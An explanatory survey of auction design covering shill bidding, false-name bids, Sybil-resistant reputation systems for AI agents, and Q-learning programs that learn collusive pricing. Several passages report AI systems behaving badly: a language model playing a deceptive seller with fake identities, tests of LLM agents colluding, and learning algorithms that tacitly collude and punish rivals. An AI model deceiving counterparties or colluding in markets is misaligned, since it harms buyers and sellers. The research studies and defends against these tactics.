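If A is the only real bidder and the seller controls all the others, any rule that makes A's payment depend on the other bids lets the seller choose the bids that make A pay the most. In a strongly shill-proof auction, therefore, a winner's payment can depend only on its own bid. Many formats meet this condition, but in every public one except the Dutch auction, where the only way to show interest is to buy, a bidder can at some point show interest without ending the auction. A shill can fake that interest, which either raises the effective reserve or makes competition look stronger, so the eventual winner pays more for some combinations of values.

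The theorem doesn't rule out a sealed first-price auction, because that auction isn't public. As long as rivals can't see the bids, a shill bid doesn't change what anyone else pays.

Optimal auctions sometimes leave the item unsold, which a platform may not want even if its sellers do. Komo and colleagues find that, among auctions that always give the item to the bidder who values it most, the Dutch auction with no reserve is the only public format that stays weakly shill-proof under every regular distribution of bidders' values. An English auction without a reserve is not shill-proof in this sense, because the seller will use shills to create a reserve.

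If the designer knows the best reserve, a faster alternative is to start an English auction at that price and, if nobody bids, let the price fall as in a Dutch auction. Fish auctions in Honolulu and Sydney and flower auctions in Istanbul work roughly this way, though Komo and colleagues don't claim that anyone designed them to stop shilling.

Like a first-price auction, the Dutch auction isn't truthful. Komo and colleagues prove that an optimal auction can have only two of the following three properties:

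- It is static, meaning that each bidder submits one sealed bid.
- It is truthful, meaning that bidders do best by acting on their true values.
- It is weakly shill-proof.

A second-price auction is static and truthful, a first-price auction is static and weakly shill-proof, and an English auction is truthful and weakly shill-proof.

To see why all three can't hold, consider a bidder who moves before some of the others. The later bidders might all be shills, so the price the early bidder pays if it wins can't depend on their bids. The price can't depend on the early bidder's own bid either, because the bidder would then bid less than the item is worth to it. But if the bidder knows that winning at this price is profitable, it should bid as high as possible to make sure of winning. The auction would then sometimes give the item to the wrong bidder, so it couldn't be optimal.

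The English auction takes many rounds, which is awkward when computing time is sold every few seconds. Komo and colleagues show that the auctioneer can sometimes end the rising-price rounds early and hold a sealed-bid second-price auction among the remaining bidders. If very high values are rare enough, a shill bid at that stage is more likely to lose the sale than to raise the price.

These theorems cover a single item sold once. They assume that bidders draw private values independently from the same distribution, the maximum number of bidders is fixed and known, and the seller has no use for the item. The result that an auction can have only two of the three properties holds even if the distribution isn't regular.

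### Dishonest auctioneers and imaginary bidders

A seller that runs its own auction may not need shills. In a second-price auction, it can falsely tell a winner who bid $100 that the second-highest bid was $99. The winner then has to pay $99 and can't prove that nobody else bid that amount. Akbarpour and Li study an auctioneer who talks to each bidder privately and can break the rules as long as what each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. They call an auction credible if such an auctioneer earns at least as much by following the rules as by cheating.

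Among optimal auctions in which only winners pay, the first-price auction is the only credible one with sealed bids. Under some technical conditions, the English auction is the only one that is both credible and truthful. An English auctioneer can invent rivals to push A higher, but A might quit at any point, and above the best reserve that risk outweighs the gain. A also never has to reveal how high it would have gone. In a second-price auction, A's bid reveals this, so a dishonest auctioneer knows how high to set a fake bid.

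Komo and colleagues prove that every strongly shill-proof optimal auction is credible, and that every credible optimal auction is weakly shill-proof.

The case for first-price auctions weakens if the seller has private costs. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) considers a seller whose secret cost of supplying the item determines its best reserve price. After hearing all the bids but one, the seller can raise its average profit by quoting the last bidder a different reserve from the one its true cost would justify. The optimal first-price auction is therefore no longer credible, and the Dutch auction may not be either, but the English auction can still be. A firm selling computing time could easily be in this position, since buyers seldom know what an idle hour costs it.

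Akbarpour and Li, like Komo and colleagues, treat the number of bidders as given. In Zeng's model, the seller can add imaginary bidders before the auction starts, when nobody knows how many real buyers will come. In a first-price auction that announces the number of bidders, this raises the price even if the imaginary bidders never make a serious bid. With values uniform between 0 and 100 and no reserve, A bids 67 when it believes there are three bidders. Adding one imaginary bidder raises A's bid to 75, and adding seven raises it to 90.

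Hiding the number of bidders removes this opportunity. Zeng calls such auctions dark and proves that the dark first-price auction is essentially the only optimal one that deters shilling by fully informed sellers, deters buyers from using several identities, and never makes a bidder pay more than the item is worth to it. If the auction announces the number, a seller that wants to rule out shilling under similarly strict conditions can do no better than a fixed posted price. Zeng cites Google's advertising exchange as a real example of a dark auction. It switched from second-price to first-price auctions in 2019, and advertisers usually don't learn how many others are bidding.

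Zeng's results also show that a second-price auction with the best reserve price gives the seller no reason to shill if a trusted third party runs the auction and keeps the bids from the seller. Komo and colleagues find the format unsafe because they assume the seller sees the bids before adding its own. They consider this assumption realistic unless cryptography or something similar prevents the seller from doing so.

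The table shows which auction formats remove the incentive to shill or lie. It assumes one item, independent private values from a regular distribution, a seller whose cost is publicly known, and the best reserve price.

| What the seller can do | Second-price | First-price | English | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter shill bids without seeing sealed bids | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Also inflate the announced number of bidders | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
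| See each move before adding a shill bid | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Lie privately to each bidder about the others | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Know every bidder's value | Unsafe | Safe if bids stay sealed | Unsafe | Safe |

### Shill bids that only mislead a learner

Most of these comparisons favor first-price auctions, but they consider only a single auction. Software that bids thousands of times a day learns from each result, and the seller or platform may control what information it receives. *Do Not Trust the Auctioneer* (Foscari, Tullii and Perchet, 2026) studies repeated first-price auctions in which shill bids don't affect who wins or what the winner pays. When the learning bidder loses, the platform is supposed to report the highest competing bid, but it instead reports the larger of that bid and a random shill bid.

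A bidder who believes the reports will overestimate the competition. Suppose A values each block at 100 and faces one rival, whose bids are uniform between 0 and 100. A's best bid is 50, which wins half the time and earns 25 per round on average. If A estimates the competition from past reports, and the shill bids in them are also uniform between 0 and 100, A appears to face two such rivals and bids 67. It wins more often but pays more each time, and its average profit falls to 22. Foscari and colleagues prove that shill bids of this kind never lower the highest bid that looks optimal to the learner. Reports also push bids up when only some of them are false.

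A bidder that knows about the practice can avoid this error but still learns more slowly. Foscari and colleagues measure this by regret, the total profit the learner gives up over T rounds compared with always making the best bid for its value. With honest reports, the learner can hold regret to about √T. If shill bids hide all the useful information, regret grows to about T^(2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regret over a million rounds is 1,000 with honest reports and 10,000 with shill bids, or 0.001 and 0.01 per round. Halving the average loss per round takes four times as many rounds at the √T rate and eight times as many at the T^(2/3) rate.

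The difference comes from how much a bidder can learn from losing. If A bids 40 and loses to an honestly reported bid of 55, it can infer that 50 would also have lost and 60 would have won. If A can't trust the reported 55, it learns only that 40 was too low and has to try other bids to see whether they would win.

Some information usually remains, because a low shill bid leaves the real bid visible. If γ is the probability of a shill bid low enough to be informative, Foscari and colleagues' algorithm achieves regret over T rounds of about √T/γ^(1/4) or T^(2/3), whichever is smaller, when conditions are favourable. They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the simplest case. When γ is 1/16, regret is only double its level at γ = 1. Over a million rounds, γ would have to fall to about one in 10,000 before the reports became useless.

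The faster rates assume that the bidder knows the distribution of shill bids and that the platform draws them independently of everything else. A real platform could tailor its false reports to each bidder and wouldn't publish the distribution. A bidder can still get the T^(2/3) rate by ignoring the reports and learning only from whether it won, which the platform can't falsify in this model.

### How often people shill, and what they gain

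Chen, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *How Serious is Shill Bidding in Online Auctions?*, estimate that about 9% of bidders on eBay Motors were shills and that 22% of listings contained shill bids, based on used Toyotas listed between June 2008 and March 2009. They scored bidders on seven traits, such as sticking to one seller's auctions, bidding early, responding quickly to rival bids, raising the price by small amounts and seldom winning. They then used a statistical model to sort the bidders into groups and labelled those with the most suspicious scores as shills.

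Listings with suspected shills started lower than others by 8% of the car's standard guide price, after statistical adjustment. They ended higher by 5.5% of the guide price, or $550 for a car with a $10,000 guide price. Their chance of a sale was only 0.4 percentage points higher.

These figures are rough, because Chen and colleagues had no confirmed cases to test the method on and had to guess which partly hidden usernames belonged to the same person. A bargain hunter who bids early, goes up in small steps and always loses would look like a shill, and listings with low starting prices probably attract such people. Real shills may also behave differently. Chen and colleagues describe a field experiment in which Grether, Porter and Shum found seven very likely shills at a car auction site in Texas. These bidders usually raised the price in large jumps, apparently to create excitement.

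Researchers who place shill bids themselves don't have to identify them afterwards. Chen and colleagues summarise two such studies. Nikitkov and Bay sold computer memory online and got prices 16–44% higher in the auctions where they shilled. Engelberg and Williams listed 30 pairs of Chicago Cubs tickets and shilled for one of each pair in the last five minutes, which raised the average price from $73.79 to $76.65. In 2008, Trevathan, Read and Goel used a program that imitated a shill in laboratory auctions, where prices rose by 1–25%.

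In *Shill Bidding and Information in eBay Auctions*, Ingebretsen Carlson and Wu (2022) let sellers decide whether to shill. They put 180 students in Barcelona into markets with one seller and four buyers. In each of 20 rounds, the seller offered two identical items, one after the other, in one-minute auctions modelled on eBay's. In two of the three versions of the experiment, the seller could pay a small fee to bid in the second auction.

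Sellers shilled in 72% of second auctions in one of these versions and 77% in the other. Prices in the second auction were about 27% higher than in the version without shilling, and prices in the first auction, where no seller could shill, were about 17% higher. Each treatment had only six independent groups, and some of the price differences were significant only at the 10% level.

Sellers earned more from the first auction, because buyers bid higher there to avoid facing a shill in the second. Buyers raised their bids too much, bidding as if they expected a shill bid of about 46 in the second auction, when the average was 27, counting sellers who didn't bid as zero. Sellers didn't earn more from the second auction, partly because those who shilled bought their own item about one time in six. Showing sellers the bids from the first auction didn't improve their results.

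Buyers can also respond to the threat of shill bids by bidding more cautiously, which hurts the seller. Ingebretsen Carlson and Wu contrast their results with an experiment by Kosmopoulou and De Silva, in which the item was worth the same to every buyer and prices fell when sellers could shill. In Ingebretsen Carlson and Wu's own experiment in Barcelona, the threat of shilling raised bids because buyers could escape it by winning early.

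### Language models as sellers

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a language model sells an item and can also bid on it under another name. Zhu and colleagues ran auctions in which language models only bid, and a program computed the winner and the price. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) comes closer, with language models as both buyers and sellers, but it tests whether sellers collude when they can message each other. So we seem to have no direct evidence on how often a model told to maximise revenue would shill, or how well it would do.

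GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly its value in Shah and colleagues' second-price auctions. That is excellent play in an honest auction, but a seller who could see the bids could use a shill bid to take nearly all of the model's profit. A model that bid below its value would lose less to such a seller.

Agents that resell tasks to each other have the motive and the opportunity to shill. Shilling would be profitable under Gemp and colleagues' subsidised second-price rule, because the buyer pays the second-highest bid and the platform adds enough for the seller to receive the highest. If the best real bid is 80 cents, an owner who bids $10 under another name pays 80 cents, receives $10 and keeps the task. The platform loses $9.20. The first-price rule they eventually chose doesn't have this flaw, because an owner who outbids everyone pays itself.

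## How one participant profits by bidding under several names

A buyer gains nothing by using several names in a second-price auction for a single item. In the earlier example, A values a block of computing time at 100 and pays B's bid of 80. If A also bids 90 under a second name, A still wins but pays 90. B can't gain either, because to win under any name it would have to outbid A and take a loss.

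Extra names help a bidder when the winner is chosen at random. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) describes a sale in which the seller fixes a price and picks the winner at random from everyone willing to pay it. If three agents are interested, each wins a third of the time, but an agent that adds a second name wins half the time. An extra name gives the same kind of advantage in a bidding ring whose members all bid the reserve price.

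Extra names can also help a bidder in a combinatorial auction, where a seller offers several items at once and accepts bids on combinations of them.

### Two names under the VCG rule

A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction chooses the allocation with the highest total value, according to the bids, and charges winners as follows:

payment = (the most the others could have had without this winner) − (what the others get with it)

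Suppose X and Y are two processors. Agent D has a job that needs both, so it values the pair at 100 and either one alone at nothing. Agent E values the pair at 80. If both agents bid honestly, D wins. E would have had 80 without D, so D pays 80 and makes a profit of 20.

Now suppose E registers twice, as E1 and E2. E1 bids 100 for X and E2 bids 100 for Y. Together they beat D's bid of 100 for the pair, and the payments are as follows:

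- **E1 pays 0.** Without E1, the others could have had at most 100, either by giving both processors to D or by giving Y to E2. With E1, E2 still gets Y, which it claims is worth 100. The difference is zero.
- **E2 pays 0**, by the same calculation with X and Y swapped.

E gets both processors for nothing and makes a profit of 80. The seller's revenue falls from 80 to 0. The allocation is also inefficient, because the processors go to an agent that values them at 80 instead of one that values them at 100.

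The trick works because the rule charges each name only for the additional harm it does. Once E2 has Y, X is useless to D, so E1 appears to harm no one by taking X. If E had bid 200 for the pair under one name, it would have paid 100 and lost 20.

If each name bids an amount b between 50 and 100, each pays 100 − b, and E's profit is 2b − 120. E therefore gains only if each name bids more than 60, well above the 40 per processor that an honest split of its value would give.

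A bidder that would have won anyway can save money by bidding under two names, without exaggerating how much it values the goods. In an example from Yokoo and colleagues, a bidder values each of two goods at 7, and a rival values the pair at 12. The bidder pays 12 if it uses one name. If it uses two names, each bidding 7 for one good, it pays 5 under each name, for a total of 10.

In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom count this among several weaknesses that explain why sellers hardly ever use VCG auctions for multiple items. Another is low revenue, which can occur even when everyone is honest. If E1 and E2 were separate agents that each really valued one processor at 100, the seller would still receive nothing, even though three customers were willing to pay 100. If one of the two stayed away, revenue would rise to 100. The rule also discourages mergers, because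 if the two agents combined, they would have to pay 100 for what they now get free.

### When extra names pay and when they backfire

Ausubel and Milgrom prove that a bidder never profits from using extra names in a VCG auction if the goods are substitutes for every bidder, meaning that a rise in the price of one good never reduces demand for another. X and Y aren't substitutes for D, since D has no use for Y if X becomes too expensive. If D instead valued each processor at 50 on its own, E1 and E2 would each pay 50, and E would spend 100 on two processors worth 80 to it.

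Conversely, if even one bidder's values break the condition, some combination of values for the other bidders makes an extra name profitable. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* gives a counterexample in which an extra name can still be profitable even though each bidder gets less and less value from additional goods.

Combinatorial auctions are most useful when bidders need several items together, which is when the substitutes condition fails. The VCG auction that Fan and colleagues designed to allocate the right to speak could have the same problem if its agents belonged to different owners. One long message can use up a token budget that two short messages could share. An agent could therefore split its message in two, bid high for each half under a separate name and pay nothing.

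But an agent that doesn't know who else is bidding takes a risk. If another agent, F, bids 90 for X alone, E1 has to pay 90, and E loses 10. Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2019), in *VCG Under False-name Attacks*, study this uncertainty in auctions of two identical items, where each bidder wants either one item or both. In one of their examples, with the numbers multiplied by 100, a bidder values the pair at 100:

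| Rival's bid | Total payment under one name | Total payment under two names |
|---|---|---|
| 80 for the pair | 80 | 60 |
| 40 for one item | 40 | 80 |

With two bidders, honest bidding under one name is an equilibrium if each bidder has at least a two-thirds chance of wanting just one item, whatever the distribution of values per item. With three or more bidders, no such threshold works for every distribution. In the distributions that Gafni and colleagues tested, the threshold rose with the number of bidders, so more competition made honest bidding harder to sustain.

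### What it costs to rule out false names

An auction is false-name-proof if bidding honestly under one name is a dominant strategy even for a participant who could use more. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no combinatorial auction can have this property and always be efficient. Their argument can be run with D, who bids 100 for the pair:

1. Suppose two separate agents each value one processor at 90. An efficient auction gives them the processors, because 180 is more than 100. Each would still have won with a bid just above 10. Since a truthful auction can't charge a winner more for bidding higher, each pays about 10 at most.
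2. Now suppose a single agent values each processor at 90. It should also win both, and it can't pay more than about 20 in total, or it would do better by posing as the two agents in step 1.
3. E values the pair at only 80, so it should lose to D. But E can claim to value each processor at 90 and win both for about 20. Honest bidding is therefore not E's best strategy.

To make an auction false-name-proof, the designer has to give up some efficiency, and the loss can be large. Guo and Conitzer (2012), in *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal*, cite a result by Iwasaki and colleagues. Under a minor condition, a false-name-proof auction of m items achieves at most 2/(m + 1) of the greatest possible total value in the worst case. This limit is two thirds for two items and one fifth for nine.

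The simplest false-name-proof design sells everything as one bundle in a second-price auction. D then wins and pays 80, as it should. But if two agents each value one processor at 90, selling the bundle to D creates a value of 100, while giving each of those agents a processor would create 180. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) proposes a more flexible protocol. It isn't always efficient either, but in simulations it created more total value than always selling one bundle.

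Even a false-name-proof auction may fail if fake bidders can win and then disappear without paying. In Guo and Conitzer's example of a VCG auction, one rival bids 4 for X and Y together, and another bids 2 for Y. A third agent values X at 1 and would lose if it bid honestly. Instead, it bids 1 for X under one name and 4 for Y under another. The first name gets X for nothing, and the second wins Y but never pays.

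The flexible protocol is vulnerable to withdrawals like this, but selling the items as a single bundle isn't. Guo and Conitzer show that protecting against them lowers the worst-case limit to 1/m. Selling one bundle already guarantees that much, so no protected design can do better in the worst case. The guarantee holds because at most m bidders can share the items, and the highest bid for the bundle is at least as large as any one of their values.

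### Large exchanges and the price of an identity

In a large market, no single bid moves prices much. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (Nag, 2025) examines whether this keeps participants from profiting by bidding under several names in BRACE, a mechanism for exchanging bundles of goods without money. BRACE computes artificial prices at which demand roughly matches supply. As the market grows, the most that one identity can gain by misreporting what it wants shrinks toward zero.

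Nag proves that this protection extends to principals only if every principal's share of the identities also shrinks toward zero. As a market grows, a principal with 100 of its 1,000 identities might come to hold 100,000 of a million. Its share stays at 10%, so if it can benefit from shifting prices, that gain may persist. BRACE's fairness guarantees have the same limitation, because an allocation that is fair between identities can be unfair between the principals behind them.

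Nag also calculates how much identities must cost to make the manipulation unprofitable. Let n be the number of identities in the market and k the number that one principal holds. In a sufficiently large market, extra identities don't pay if the total cost of holding k of them is at least

k·K·n^(−1/2 + ε) + M·k/n

The first term, where K is a constant and ε is a small positive number, limits the gain from misreporting through each identity. The second term limits the gain from moving prices, and M combines how strongly identities affect prices with how strongly prices affect a principal's payoff.

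The required cost per identity falls as the market grows. If the market becomes 100 times larger, the first part of that cost falls to roughly a tenth and the second to a hundredth. But a principal that wants to keep a 10% share would need 100 times as many identities, so its total cost could rise about tenfold.

The formula doesn't give a price in dollars, because K and M depend on the market and Nag doesn't estimate them. It also assumes that demand changes smoothly and that each market has only one set of balancing prices, which Nag expects to fail in some cases.

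### Why software makes names cheap

A person who wants to appear as several bidders has to maintain several accounts and act differently in each. In many digital markets, a new identity requires only a new cryptographic key, and one AI model can run any number of identities. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that owners had registered more than 550,000 AI-agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October 2026.

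Fake reviews of agents are cheap too. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Xiong and colleagues of three blockchains that use ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents and recording feedback about them. A single top-rated review was enough to push the median agent's score past a trust threshold of 90, at a median cost of 0.3 to 5.5 cents. The study also flagged 59–91% of reviewers as likely participants in coordinated campaigns. The flags don't prove fraud, since they rely on signs such as the same source having first funded several reviewers' accounts.

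False names also avoid most of the problems that break up bidding rings. E doesn't need to share its profit with E1 and E2, persuade them to reveal their values or worry that they will cheat. Yokoo and colleagues describe false-name bidding as a very restricted form of collusion that is easier to carry out. Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues (2025) show in *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* that false names also distort measures of market concentration that count identities instead of the decision-makers behind them.

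### One deceptive seller with up to nine identities

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested whether language models acting as buyers would be deceived by a seller with many identities. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One deceptive principal controlled none, three, six or nine of the sellers, and advertised poor cars as better ones. It gave its identities different writing styles so that their listings wouldn't look alike.

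In each round, a buyer saw up to five randomly chosen listings, each showing a description, a price and the seller's reputation, but no recognisable name. The buyer could buy one car or pass. Buyers then voted on whether the description had been accurate, and a seller's reputation was the share of positive votes among its last ten. New identities started at 0.8. When an identity fell below 0.3, the principal replaced it with a new one.

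Gemini 3 Flash played all the sellers, and the buyers were Gemini, Claude Sonnet or GPT models. With three fake identities, the deceptive principal took less than 5% of the market's revenue. With nine, it took 10–17%, depending on the buyer model, and Gemini buyers were the hardest to fool.

The principal earned more by adding fake identities, but each one earned little. When it ran nine of the twelve sellers, each fake identity took 1–2% of revenue on average, while each honest seller took 28–30%. The fraud also reduced trade. Buyers placed about ten bids per round when there were three fake identities and six when there were nine.

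Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations, while the fake identities' scores fell to 0.4–0.5. This gap was a clear warning, but buyers didn't use it consistently. Buyers could see reputations in these markets, so the results don't show how much worse they would have done without that information.

In tests with six fake identities and Gemini buyers, instructing the buyers to check prices, descriptions and reputations against each other cut the deceptive principal's revenue share by about 30% and took the buyers from large losses to nearly breaking even. Karten and colleagues also trained a small model to be a more careful buyer. After training, it detected 92% of the fake identities' listings, up from 88%, but it still bought from deceptive sellers 11% of the time.

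The experiment tests deceptive selling rather than shill bidding, because sellers post prices and the fake identities never bid on each other's cars. The experiment shows how well models resist a seller that can discard a bad reputation, but it provides little evidence about whether a model would discover E's trick in a VCG auction.

### Deposits, fees and verified identity

A refundable deposit discourages bidders from winning and disappearing, but it wouldn't stop E, because both of E's names win, owe nothing and get their deposits back. Guo and Conitzer point out that small deposits may not deter withdrawals, while large ones keep out honest bidders who are short of cash. Rerunning the auction after a withdrawal is also risky, because a cheat can use the first round to learn what others bid.

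A non-refundable fee of at least 40 per name would stop E, which needs two names to make its profit of 80. But D makes only 20 when it wins honestly, so the same fee would drive D away.

Verifying identity is a more direct solution. If the auctioneer knows that E1 and E2 have the same principal, it can treat their bids as one bid of 200 for the pair and charge E 100. The auctioneer has to verify the principal rather than each agent, because one principal may legitimately run many agents.

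Even perfect identity checks wouldn't protect the auction from collusion between separate participants. Ausubel and Milgrom show that bidders who would lose if they bid honestly can profit by colluding in a VCG auction. If two separate agents each value one processor at 40, they can each bid 100 and together win both processors without paying anything.

### Reputation that costs money to fake

Ratings could show a buyer how good a provider is, which verified identity doesn't, but fake customers can inflate them. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose calculating ratings from payments that agents have already made. They use 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, from x402, a system that lets software pay for online services automatically.

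To rate a provider that a buyer has never used, Anduin looks for the buyer's co-users, meaning other buyers who have paid one of the same providers, and checks whether they have also paid the new one. It treats each payment as a pipe whose capacity is the amount paid. The new provider's rating is the amount that can flow to it from the buyer through a provider the buyer already uses and then a co-user.

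A cheat can create a thousand fake customers and have them pay its own service, which costs only transaction fees because the money comes back. But the fake customers become co-users with the real buyer only if they also pay a provider that the buyer already uses, and the cheat doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that a cheat who spends $50 on these outside payments can't raise its rating above 50, whether it uses one fake customer or a thousand.

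The table compares rating methods on 813 buyers who later tried a new provider. It shows how often each method ranked that provider first, and how much a cheat would have to spend to get its own service ranked high for all 813 buyers.

| Rating based on | Next provider ranked first | Cost of top rank | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of co-users who paid | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
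| Amount co-users paid | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Anduin, basic version | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, amplified version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The basic version limits every rating to the buyer's own spending, which produces many ties. The amplified version removes that limit and predicts almost as well as counting co-users, but costs 23 times as much to manipulate. The $8,259 is 20% of the 813 buyers' total spending. Targeting only the biggest spender would take $291, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending.

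These costs assume that the cheat doesn't already control a provider the buyer uses. A dishonest firm could get around them by first offering one cheap and reliable service. Anduin also can't give a new buyer any ratings until that buyer has paid someone, and the test measures whether buyers chose a provider, not whether the service was good. Rating sellers doesn't stop a buyer like E from bidding twice, either.

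Zhang and colleagues' AgentValve instead limits how much honest agents can lose. Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the payer to the recipient. If honest agents have extended a total of $20 of trust to a cheat's identities, they can't have more than $20 at risk with the cheat at any time, however many more identities it creates. The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities. But approving a typical payment cost 4–21 cents, while the median payment in the x402 data was one cent.

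## How learning algorithms come to collude without being told to

Members of a bidding ring can punish cheating in later rounds without communicating, but someone still has to devise the scheme. In experiments, programs designed only to maximise their own profit have reached collusive prices by trial and error. Most of these experiments use Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the profit from each action.

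### One step of Q-learning

Suppose two programs bid in repeated first-price auctions for items worth 1 to each of them. Each program keeps a table with one number, Q(b), for every possible bid b. Q(b) estimates the total profit, now and in all later rounds, from bidding b now and then bidding as well as possible. After bidding b and earning a profit of r, the program replaces Q(b) with

(1 − α)·Q(b) + α·(r + δ·max Q)

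Here max Q is the highest number in the table and δ is the discount factor. The learning rate, α, sets how far one result moves the estimate.

Let α be 0.05 and δ be 0.99. If both programs have been bidding 0.30, each wins half the time and earns 0.35 per round on average, so Q(0.30) is about 0.35/(1 − 0.99) = 35. Suppose Q(0.35) is 34. One program tries 0.35, wins and earns 0.65. Its new estimate for 0.35 is

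0.95 × 34 + 0.05 × (0.65 + 0.99 × 35) = 34.065

The rest of the program's table stays the same. After 29 such wins, 0.35 replaces 0.30 as the bid with the highest estimate. The rival, which bid 0.30 and lost, lowers its estimate for 0.30 from 35 to 34.98.

A program that always chose the bid with the highest estimate might never try 0.35. Q-learning programs therefore sometimes choose at random, and experimenters usually reduce how often they do so as the program learns. In some versions, the program also keeps a separate set of estimates for each combination of bids or prices in the previous round, which lets it react to what its rival just did.

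### Prices that recover after a price war

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two Q-learning programs set prices for competing products. Each program remembered both prices from the previous round. The products differed slightly, so the cheaper one attracted more customers but not all of them. Each program chose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, which maximizes the two firms' combined profit. Each had to learn 3,375 estimates, one for each of its 15 prices after each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices. A session normally ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds, and Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings.

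They measured the result by the profit gain:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain is 0% under competition and 100% under perfect collusion. It averaged between 70% and 90% across all the learning rates and amounts of experimentation tested, and 85% in the setting studied most closely.

Calvano and colleagues tested whether the programs kept prices high by punishing price cuts or had simply failed to learn that undercutting pays. They forced one program to cut its price for a single round, then let both continue with their learned strategies. The other program responded by cutting its own price, and prices then climbed gradually, usually returning to their old level within five to seven rounds. The punishment made the price cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the forced cut was small, both programs priced below it in the next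 round, which fits punishment better than a simple drift back to the old prices.

The programs never used the standard punishment from theory, which is to compete forever after one deviation. Because they keep experimenting, a pair that punished this way would soon be stuck at low prices.

Programs without a memory made only modest gains, as theory predicts, because they can't punish a rival. Programs that gave little weight to future profits did little better. With a discount factor of 0.35, the gain was 16%, of which up to 12 points could come from the limited choice of prices. Adding firms weakened collusion but didn't end it. The gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. When one of the two firms entered and left the market at random, the gain fell below 60%, and many deviations became profitable.

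### Low bids in first-price auctions

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, tested even simpler programs in auctions. Two Q-learning bidders each valued every item at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. They kept no record of earlier rounds beyond their Q-tables, and the only feedback they received was whether they had won and how much profit they had made. In theory, competition should push both bids to 0.95 in first-price and second-price auctions.

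Banchio and Skrzypacz repeated each experiment 1,000 times. After a million auctions, average revenue was 0.95 in the second-price format and 0.24 in the first-price format. The second-price bidders always ended at 0.95, while the first-price bidders settled on low bids that varied between repetitions but were nearly always equal to each other within one.

This result reverses the ranking for human rings, which are more stable in second-price auctions because members gain nothing by cheating. That argument is about whether an existing agreement will last. Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders have no agreement, so the question is whether they learn to bid low by trial and error.

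Suppose two algorithms are each bidding 0.30 in a first-price auction for an item worth 1 to both. One tries 0.35, wins every time and adopts it. The other keeps losing at 0.30, lowers its estimate of what that bid earns and starts trying others. If it also settles on 0.35, each again wins half the time but now earns 0.325 per round instead of 0.35. Their estimates for 0.35 fall until 0.30, which both last used when it paid well, looks better again, and both eventually return to it.

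In a first-price auction, the programs can also come back down from high bids. Against a rival bidding 0.30, a bid of 0.95 earns 0.05 and a bid of 0.35 earns 0.65, so a program that has outbid its rival by a wide margin learns to bid one increment above the rival's bid. In a second-price auction, both bids earn 0.70 because the winner pays the rival's 0.30. The higher bidder has no incentive to bid less, and the lower bidder has to raise its bid until both reach 0.95.

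Banchio and Skrzypacz checked this explanation against three others:

- **Second-price auctions have a dominant strategy, which is easier to learn.** They tried auctions in which the winner pays a mix of its own bid and the losing bid. These have no dominant strategy, but the programs still competed fully when the price was close to the second-price one.
- **Fewer deviations are profitable in a first-price auction, so random experiments miss them.** They restricted experiments to neighbouring bids, which removes most of this difference, and the results hardly changed.
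- **Second-price bidders never happen to find low bids.** They started both programs at 0.40. With enough experimentation, the second-price bidders climbed back to 0.95 and the first-price bidders stayed low.

When they added an artificial pull toward lower bids, second-price bidders ended up below the competitive level too, which supports their explanation.

The low bids aren't stable, because if one program fixed its bid at 0.30, the other would learn to bid 0.35 and win every time. In a run of 100 million auctions in which the programs never stopped experimenting, the first-price bidders kept moving between several low pairs of bids. They rarely reached the most profitable pair, 0.05 each, because a bid of 0.05 hardly ever wins while the rival is still choosing at random. They found that pair more often when Banchio and Skrzypacz added bids of zero and below, which amount to staying out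 of the auction.

An outside bidder who bids at random between 0 and 1 also reduces the gains from collusion. The two programs would then do best to bid 0.50 each, but they mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65.

With three learning bidders, low bids in the first-price auction were harder to sustain at the usual discount factor of 0.99, but they returned at 0.999. The second-price auction stayed competitive. Banchio and Skrzypacz report results for different discount factors only with three bidders. Both values are far above 0.67, the minimum for a ring of three in the simple model, so that model can't explain the difference. In Q-learning, the discount factor also affects the speed of learning. Calvano and colleagues note that the weight of a new profit relative to old information is roughly α(1 − δ), which is ten times smaller at 0.999 than at 0.99. The low bids may therefore have returned as much because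 the bidders forgot more slowly as because they were more patient.

### When more information raises bids, and when it lowers them

In Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations, telling first-price bidders the lowest bid that would have won nearly eliminated the collusion, and bids rose to about 0.90. A program with this information can calculate what every possible bid would have earned and update its whole table after each round. Once both programs have moved to 0.35, each can calculate that 0.30 would now earn nothing. Its estimate for 0.30 falls, which removes the incentive to go back. Google began giving advertisers this information when it switched its advertising exchange to the first-price format.

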